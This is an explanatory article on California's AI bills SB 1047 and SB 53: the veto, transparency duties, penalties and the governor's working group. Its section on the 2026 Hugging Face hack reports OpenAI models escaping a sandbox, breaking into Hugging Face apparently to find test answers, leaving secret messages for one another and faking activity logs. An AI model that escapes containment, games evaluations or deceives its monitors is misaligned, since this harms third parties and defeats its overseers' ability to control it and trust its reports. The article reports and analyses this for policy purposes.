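# Scott Wiener's 2025 TechCrunch interview on redesigning SB 53 after the SB 1047 veto

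## The interview and the defeat of SB 1047

In September 2025 Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch interviewed Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, about two bills to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in California. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the first, SB 1047, a year earlier. The legislature passed the second, SB 53, in the month of the interview, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The interview is known for three explanations of why SB 53 differed from SB 1047: it relied on transparency rather than liability, it built on recommendations from a working group that Newsom convened after the veto, and the AI industry had changed. The account below relies on Wiener's other public statements and does not quote the interview.

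Wiener became interested in AI safety through his district, where many of the leading AI companies and their employees are based. He has said that people at AI labs and startups invited him to dinners and salons, where they told him they worried that safety depended on non-binding pledges. In November 2026, San Francisco voters elected him to the congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, vacates in January (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*).

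Developers train an AI model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations, mostly additions and multiplications, over large amounts of data. Both bills use the number of operations to measure a model's size. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Liability means that a developer can face penalties or damages when its model causes harm. A transparency requirement means that a developer must disclose what it does about risk, but it doesn't require any particular measures.

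### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His office's release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, set the bill's threshold at 10^26 operations and described a model of that size as substantially more powerful than any then in existence. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), added the condition that training cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer if the extra training was large and expensive enough.

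Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down. Critical harm covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

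The bill required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause such harm, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Its strictest rule barred anyone from releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. It also required developers to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, to undergo a yearly compliance audit by an outside auditor. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations updating the computing threshold.

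The attorney general could sue over violations and seek damages, court orders and civil penalties scaled to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Much of this depended on whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rival companies' protocols.

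The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and begun planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

### The 2024 campaign

Wiener gave his fullest account of the campaign in a Lawfare podcast, *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He says it began in September 2023 with SB 294, an "intent bill", which is an outline that legislators publish to get comments before writing the full bill. He recalls texting the link to venture capitalists and senior people in technology, including some he expected to dislike it, and hearing almost nothing back. He then sent drafts of SB 1047 to people who would later oppose it. Some did not reply, and others told him it looked reasonable. After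 he introduced the bill, about three more months passed quietly before a few large Twitter accounts that favor the fastest possible AI development attacked it.

The documents support much of this. The 2023 release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, included a request for feedback and already contained safety testing, disclosure, customer checks by cloud companies and "strong liability" for damage from foreseeable risks. The liability in SB 1047 should not have surprised anyone who read that outline. The votes are also consistent with a late fight over the bill. It passed the Senate by 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024 and the Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It is less clear why the early months were so quiet. Wiener guesses that people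 were busy, or thought the bill would die without their help.

Wiener also stresses how much he changed the bill. The legislature's record shows ten amended versions between March and August. He most often mentions the changes affecting open-source models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run and alter it. In *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, August 2024), he explained that developers would no longer have to be able to shut down a model that had left their possession. Anyone who heavily fine-tuned someone else's model would become responsible for it. Later that month, after suggestions from the AI company Anthropic, he dropped a planned Frontier Model Division, along with the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. He kept the Board of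 Frontier Models.

None of this won over the main opponents. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, listed the venture capital firm a16z, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the critics. They argued that the bill should have regulated uses of models rather than the models themselves. They said developers could not know what customers would do with a model, so vague duties backed by lawsuits would frighten startups and open-source projects and leave the field to a few rich companies. Ng said he had given Wiener feedback but saw little response to it in the amendments, which seems at odds with Wiener's account of being open to feedback. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought in June that the bill came too early and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies.

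Liability was among the business lobby's main objections to the bill. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), a letter dated 6 September, a coalition of trade groups complained of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". They compared this to making an engine's designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around it. They also objected to the shutdown capability, the customer checks, and the use of computing power and cost as a stand-in for danger.

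The engine comparison overstates the bill. The bill required reasonable care, which is a lower standard than a guarantee, and it excluded harm that the developer's own work on the model had not caused or materially enabled. But the complaint had some merit. The safety protocol had to address what later modifications might make possible, including the removal of safeguards by someone else, and a developer cannot take back a model after publishing it. The bill left the courts to decide how much care is reasonable when someone else does the damage.

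Wiener replied in August 2024 that people could already sue AI developers, and that developers' existing liability was far broader than anything in the bill. The bill's duties added to existing law without replacing any of it, so developers were right to count them as new exposure, even if he was right about their existing liability. He also told a16z and Y Combinator in a public letter that the attorney general could sue only if a developer skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The final text went further, allowing penalties for an imminent threat to public safety before any catastrophe occurred, as well as court orders.

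Looking back, Wiener says that both camps projected their hopes and fears onto the bill and described something larger than what he had written. Opponents did so in at least one clear case. He accused people at a16z of telling developers that the bill would send them to prison, which he called absolutely false. The claim had a thin basis in the text at that point, because developers had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which is a crime. But it greatly exaggerated a bill whose main penalties were civil, and the August amendments removed the perjury penalty.

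Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of the year, but that sum covers dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047, so the amount spent on the bill is unclear. Supporters of the bill included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry who signed a letter to Newsom. Anthropic said it was broadly in favor by the end but did not fully endorse the bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it.

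Newsom voiced doubts about the bill before he decided whether to sign it. On 17 September, at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, he said California dominated AI and he did not want to lose that, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He said he was trying to separate the demonstrable risks from the hypothetical ones. Fortune (2024) has a fuller version of his remark about a chilling effect, in which he expressed particular concern about the open-source community.

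### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message to the Senate (Newsom, 2024) is several pages long, and Wiener has called it the longest he has ever seen. In it, Newsom makes three main arguments.

Newsom first objected to the thresholds. SB 1047 selected models by the amount and cost of the computation used to make them, but he thought the law should consider actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". The Chamber of Commerce had made nearly the same point three weeks earlier. The concern is fair for any size threshold, but Newsom apparently didn't consider it decisive, since he signed SB 53, which includes the same figure of 10^26 operations.

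His next objection was that the bill ignored whether an AI system was deployed in a high-risk setting, used for critical decisions or used with sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to even a large system's basic functions. Wiener answered that Newsom was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two complaints are compatible, because a law based on actual risk might cover a dangerous small model and exempt a harmless use of a large one. But SB 1047 was about catastrophes, and the setting is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The same general-purpose model can draft an email for one user and help another plan a cyberattack, and the developer has to decide on safeguards before it knows who the users will be.

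The third argument was about evidence. Newsom would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he pointed to work by the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies as a better model. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the bill. The bill did allow for some new evidence. It would have required developers to consider the federal institute's guidance and a state agency to revise the computing threshold every year from 2027. But Newsom had the stronger argument on this point, because no state body had set out the evidence for the bill before the legislature voted on it.

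The word "liability" does not appear in Newsom's veto message, and he raised no objection to lawsuits or penalties as such. He also did not mention open-source developers, whom he had worried about at Dreamforce twelve days earlier. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that safety protocols must be adopted and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

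This matters for the first of the three explanations. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues in October 2025 that SB 1047 was a liability law and that this "didn't fly". That accurately describes the campaign, in which trade groups and investors focused on liability, but it is a wrong, or at least incomplete, description of Newsom's stated reasons. Newsom may have cared more about liability than he put in writing, since a governor who worries about chilling innovation is probably thinking partly of lawsuits, but the veto message alone cannot establish that.

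Wiener also misremembered a smaller detail of the veto message. He said "I think" Newsom had written in it that the bill had created its own weather system, but the phrase does not appear there. Newsom said it on stage at Dreamforce, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reported on the day of the veto.

### From the veto to the signing of SB 53

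On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted outside experts to advise on safeguards, which led to the working group. Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. By his account, he first filled it with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and waited for the group's report before adding more. The Senate passed the bill by 37 to 0 on 28 May, and the group published its final report in June. After several rounds of amendment, the Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

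## Transparency requirements in place of liability

In his October 2025 interview with Frazier and colleagues, Wiener contrasted SB 1047, the liability law that "didn't fly", with SB 53, which he called a transparency law. According to his office's September 2025 press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

The release is right about harm, but the two bills overlap more than Wiener's contrast suggests. SB 1047 would also have made redacted versions of developers' safety records public, according to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. And SB 53 includes duties that the state can enforce with fines, such as requiring every large developer to follow its own safety document.

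### What developers must disclose

The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

The enacted text of SB 53, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical,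 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). The law lets the developer decide how to address each topic, so a company could set its thresholds very high and still comply. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

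Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller developers need only provide a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the part outside evaluators played, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can include all this in the system card, the technical document developers often publish alongside a model.

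A model that a company uses only internally needs no public report. Instead, a large developer sends OES, the state's emergency services office, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that if a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and no minimum standard applies to them, it has a reason to make fewer or to do them less rigorously. SB 53 guards against this only partly, by requiring the framework to describe how the company assesses and manages risks from internal use.

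Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts in 15 days, but the law lets it amend its report later. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, OES must give the governor and the legislature an anonymized summary of the reports each year.

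The law also protects some whistleblowers. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that existing law covered only reports of lawbreaking, while SB 53 lets people report conduct that is dangerous but legal. This is a real addition, but it covers few people. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents qualify, so an engineer on another team who sees a danger but no violation gains no new protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility, and the committee's analysis confirms that one of them removed contractors, which excludes independent testers and auditors.

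Covered employees have a strong remedy for retaliation. They can sue, and once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

### Penalties without liability for harm

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

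SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company writes that outside experts will test any model above a certain capability threshold before release, and then releases such a model untested, the state could fine it even if nobody was harmed. SB 1047 would instead have required the company to take reasonable care. Because SB 53 lets companies write the promises that bind them, it probably encourages cautious lawyers to promise less.

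If a model injures people while the developer is following its own framework, SB 53 gives the victims no new legal claim, but it does not limit their rights or remedies under existing law. A framework might help someone suing for negligence by showing what risks the developer knew about and what it had said it would do.

According to the committee's analysis, SB 1047's maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, regardless of the model's cost.

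| Computing cost of the training run | SB 1047, first violation | SB 1047, later violation | SB 53, each violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $1 million |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest company the penalty can apply to, and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion. To match SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation, the attorney general would have to prove ten separate violations of SB 53 for the cheaper model and a hundred for the more expensive one.

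These figures overstate the difference somewhat, because the bills penalize different things. SB 1047's largest penalties depended on actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so the state might never have had grounds to seek them. SB 53's penalties can apply to ordinary violations, such as failing to file a required report.

Transparency bills can also carry higher maximum penalties. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed up to $10 million, as much as SB 1047's maximum for a first violation on a $100 million training run, before late amendments cut this to $1 million. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act, a similar disclosure bill, that allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. Trade groups still called SB 53's $1 million maximum excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes. But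 SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so the penalty for a clerical error is unlikely to be near the maximum.

### Whether a developer may have no safety policy

With fines this small, much depends on how customers, investors and the public react to what companies disclose. Wiener openly relies on this. He told Frazier and colleagues that a company without a safety policy would have to say so. Alan Rozenshtein, one of the interviewers, had asked whether this was a loophole and whether embarrassment was supposed to discipline such companies. Wiener agreed that there would be "blowback" and predicted that few companies, if any, would choose to go without a policy.

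The committee's analysis supports his reading. It describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, and "whether" implies that a developer could answer no.

The statute is harder to read that way, at least for large developers. It requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which it defines as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A statement that a company has no such protocols isn't a framework, and failing to publish a compliant document is a violation. A large developer could perhaps admit to doing nothing on a single topic, such as outside assessment, since it only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, but a blanket admission would probably break the law. Courts start from the words of a statute, so Wiener seems to have described the law as weaker than it is.

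Wiener made SB 53's requirements for smaller developers sound stronger than they are. He said companies with less than $500 million in revenue must disclose a summary of their safety policy, but the enacted text requires only the short transparency report, which has no section on safety policy. A small company can therefore train a frontier model without having a policy on catastrophic risk or disclosing that it lacks one.

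It is too early to know how well public reaction works as a deterrent, but some evidence from 2026 is discouraging. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. All four still publish safety policies, so Wiener's narrow prediction holds. The worry is that a company can weaken its policy and still avoid the embarrassment of having none.

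### Compelled speech and trade secrets

A law that requires companies to publish information is open to challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Rozenshtein raised this with Wiener. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require businesses to disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information that served a government interest. A developer could argue that its views on whether a model might cause a catastrophe are neither factual nor uncontroversial.

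Wiener had lost a dispute over compelled corporate speech as a San Francisco supervisor. He passed a law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, and the city had to repeal it because it was losing in court. He thinks the Supreme Court has since taken corporate speech rights much too far. His main reply to the free speech objection was that if the government could not compel companies to disclose safety information, it could not require financial filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission either, a conclusion he called ridiculous. He also said courts had rejected a similar objection by the Chamber of Commerce to his law on corporate carbon emissions.

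The comparison with financial filings works for much of SB 53, because release dates, test results and the names of outside evaluators are facts about what a company has done. It works less well for a company's judgment of how likely its model is to help someone build a weapon. Rozenshtein offered a better defense, arguing that a developer has to report only what it has done, and that if it prefers not to speculate about catastrophes, it can say that. But that defense relies on the lenient reading of the framework duty. If large developers must have protocols for catastrophic risk, as the statute's wording suggests, they can't avoid the subject by reporting that they have no view.

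The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised a more practical objection about trade secrets. They argued that the law should exempt confidential information without making developers justify each redaction. They also warned that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the confidential summaries held at OES.

The law lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Wiener conceded that some companies might "redact out everything" and said the state would deal with that if it happened. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, so the state may have to open an investigation or sue before it can check whether a redaction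 was justified.

### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 the incident rules faced their first major test. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure how well its models could hack. The models ran in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the hacking test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its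 models were responsible.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

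Late amendments to SB 53 had limited some incident categories to events that cause actual harm. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only category that could still apply. A rule covering loss of control without injury would clearly have included this incident.

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In July, KQED had attributed the gap to an express exclusion for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill inside a sandbox. In 2025, Wiener's office had illustrated the rule with a model that lies about its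 safeguards during "routine testing", so testing in general was never exempt.

In July, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the hack met each element of the deception rule and found the answer unclear. They thought the evaluation exclusion arguably did not apply. The deception element was unresolved because the public did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest element to satisfy, because the hack caused little financial damage and no injuries, and fell far short of mass harm.

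Later evidence strengthened the case for deception. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. METR published its findings in late August, after Snow's statement. The risk element is also arguable, because an incident only has to demonstrate increased risk, not cause catastrophic harm. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and these models did both on a small scale. OES may still be right, but a reasonable official could have decided the other way.

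An incident report would have given the state little information in any case. It needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, and the public would not have seen it. People learned of OpenAI's part in the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose thirteen writers include a leader of Newsom's working group, defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but lists adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself had by then asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation.

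Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, and that he had worked with Newsom on a bill that was meaningful and "that he would sign". By September he was comparing it less favorably with SB 1047, telling Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack because an event could trigger it in several ways.

He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047's final text defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through a model acting autonomously without a user's request, a critical failure of technical controls, or certain other events. The incident did not have to involve deception or injury. OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had increased, but it would have had fewer grounds for staying silent.

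Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack is much less certain, since its ban on releasing dangerous models would not have stopped an internal test. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to take more precautions. California has since created a state-recognized system for outside audits of AI through two other laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom's office answered criticism of the veto by pointing to SB 53, which a spokesperson said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

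SB 53 may still apply to the hack in another way. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If OpenAI failed to follow its framework, that would be a violation even if the hack was not a reportable incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

In September, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made a separate accusation that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is an allegation and not a finding by the state, but SB 53 was written to punish the kind of broken promise it describes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, had told the August hearing that it was "unclear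 to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

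## What the governor's working group recommended and what SB 53 adopted

In September 2025, Wiener's office announced that SB 53 "enacts recommendations" of the working group that Newsom convened after the veto. That is mostly true of the rules on disclosure and incident reporting. But the legislature left out independent evaluation, the group's main safeguard against misleading disclosures, and chose a kind of threshold that the group had cautioned against.

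### The working group and its report

The group's three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that two of them had opposed SB 1047 and that the third was more sympathetic. He did not name them, though Li had criticized the bill publicly. Newsom clearly hadn't picked the group to please Wiener, so its support for parts of his approach is some evidence in their favor.

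According to Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Newsom asked the group for "workable guardrails" and a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. The request closely followed his complaint in the veto message that SB 1047 lacked such an analysis. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill.

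Experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and the working group found some evidence for each view without settling on one forecast. It argued that policymakers could still act before a harm occurred, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. It also cited companies' own test results, including OpenAI's April 2025 report that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The group's view of evidence was closer to Wiener's than to that of critics who had dismissed such risks as hypothetical.

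The group called its approach "trust but verify". It reasoned that developers know the most about their models, so the state should require them to disclose what they know, and outsiders should be able to check those disclosures. They would also give lawmakers better evidence for later rules. These are reasons to start with transparency whether or not liability was unpopular.

### How Wiener built the bill

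When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it only declared that the legislature intended to act on frontier models. In late February he amended it to add whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The Senate passed this narrower version 37 to 0 in May, so that vote is weak evidence of support for the transparency rules added later. Eight senators voted against the full version in September.

CalCompute is meant to give startups and academic researchers free or cheap access to computing power. SB 53 provides only for planning the computing cluster. If the legislature funds the work, a 14-member consortium must produce a plan by 1 January 2027. Universities and national laboratories, labor organizations, public interest groups and technology experts get seats. The consortium must try to place the cluster at the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. None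 of this came from the working group, which treated public funding for AI research as outside its scope.

On 9 July, about three weeks after the working group's final report, Wiener added transparency provisions to SB 53. Large companies would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general. He called the bill "a work in progress". The Assembly's privacy committee approved a version that also required independent audits from 2030. Amendments in early September removed the audits and sent incident reports to the state Office of Emergency Services (OES) instead of the attorney general.

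The order of events supports Wiener's account, but SB 1047 had already included published safety protocols, incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protections, so he did not need the group for these ideas. The group's experts, whom Newsom had chosen, added a justification for some of them.

### What the law took from the report

The group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what older technology, such as a search engine, already made possible. SB 53 adopts this advice. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if people can find it in substantially similar form outside a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Repeating a textbook's description of a pathogen would therefore not count as a catastrophic risk, but turning scattered research papers into instructions for an amateur probably would.

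SB 53 is meant to rest on evidence but, a little oddly, deals only with catastrophes, where the evidence is weaker. Bommasani and colleagues listed scams, sexual deepfakes, bias and privacy violations among the harms with established evidence, and AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control among those where the evidence was growing but unclear. The law's focus still makes some sense, because compulsory disclosure is most useful where companies hold most of the evidence and the public has little.

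The group drew on the history of tobacco to argue for disclosing risk assessments. In the 1950s, cigarette companies funded public statements stressing uncertainty about smoking, although their own research confirmed that it was harmful. In 1998, the four largest companies settled with state attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The group used this history to show that a company can know far more about a product's dangers than its customers or the government do. It did not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

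SB 53 adopts this recommendation for models that large developers release by requiring the developers to publish summaries of their assessments. The law is weaker for models that companies use only internally, because late amendments made those summaries confidential. It also omits two of the five areas in which the group wanted more openness. One is how developers obtain training data, which another California law partly covers. The other is how people use models after release, where major developers averaged 15% in a 2024 transparency index, their lowest score.

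The group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so. SB 53 follows this closely. OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The group also advised starting with a narrow list of incidents, so that officials would not be overwhelmed by reports, and widening it as they learned more. It suggested that lawmakers consider letting the agency widen the list itself. SB 53 has the narrow list, but it lets OES issue regulations only to recognize equivalent federal rules, so adding a new kind of incident takes another law. Now that OES has decided that the Hugging Face hack fell outside the list, leaving out that power looks like a serious mistake.

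The working group noted that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, which could leave an employee who reported it unprotected. SB 53 follows the group's suggestion and protects reports of dangerous conduct as well as illegal conduct. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. Trade groups objected that researchers often disagree about what is dangerous, so neither employers nor employees would know which reports qualified for protection.

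SB 53's new whistleblower protection excludes contractors and some employees. Removing contractors did not contradict a recommendation from the working group, which had left their coverage an open question because it would improve accountability but cost companies more. However, the group also observed that most whistleblower laws cover all of an organization's employees.

### Independent evaluation

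In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the tobacco passage to support SB 53's transparency reports. The quotation ends before the working group's next point, that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can mislead the public even when the evidence is available. The group thought independent verification was also necessary.

The working group wrote that thousands of outside researchers are willing to test AI models, far more than any company employs or hires, and that they have less commercial reason to play down what they find. But many companies' terms of service forbid such research, and researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. The group therefore favored a safe harbor that would legally protect people who test models in the public interest. SB 53 does not include one.

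SB 53 does not require anyone to hire an outside evaluator. The audits planned for 2030, which were removed from the bill, would have checked whether developers were complying with the law. In its analysis, the committee acknowledged that the audits matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and listed their removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. A large developer still has to report how much it involved outside evaluators, but it can probably comply by reporting that it used none.

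The audits would have only partly met the group's recommendation. The group wanted outsiders to assess the risks directly, and confirming that a company followed its own framework doesn't show that its model is safe. Still, the audits would have checked compliance, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, described as unclear in August 2026. Without them, the state has to rely on whistleblowers, journalists and its own investigations to find out whether companies are keeping their promises.

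The immaturity of the field was a reasonable argument for delaying audits, but it was a stronger objection to SB 1047 than to SB 53. People who commented on the group's draft pointed out that there were few established evaluators and no agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. SB 1047 would have started audits in 2026, whereas SB 53 would have allowed more than four years to fix these problems.

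In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to act by 1 January 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, unregistered auditors may not carry out covered audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

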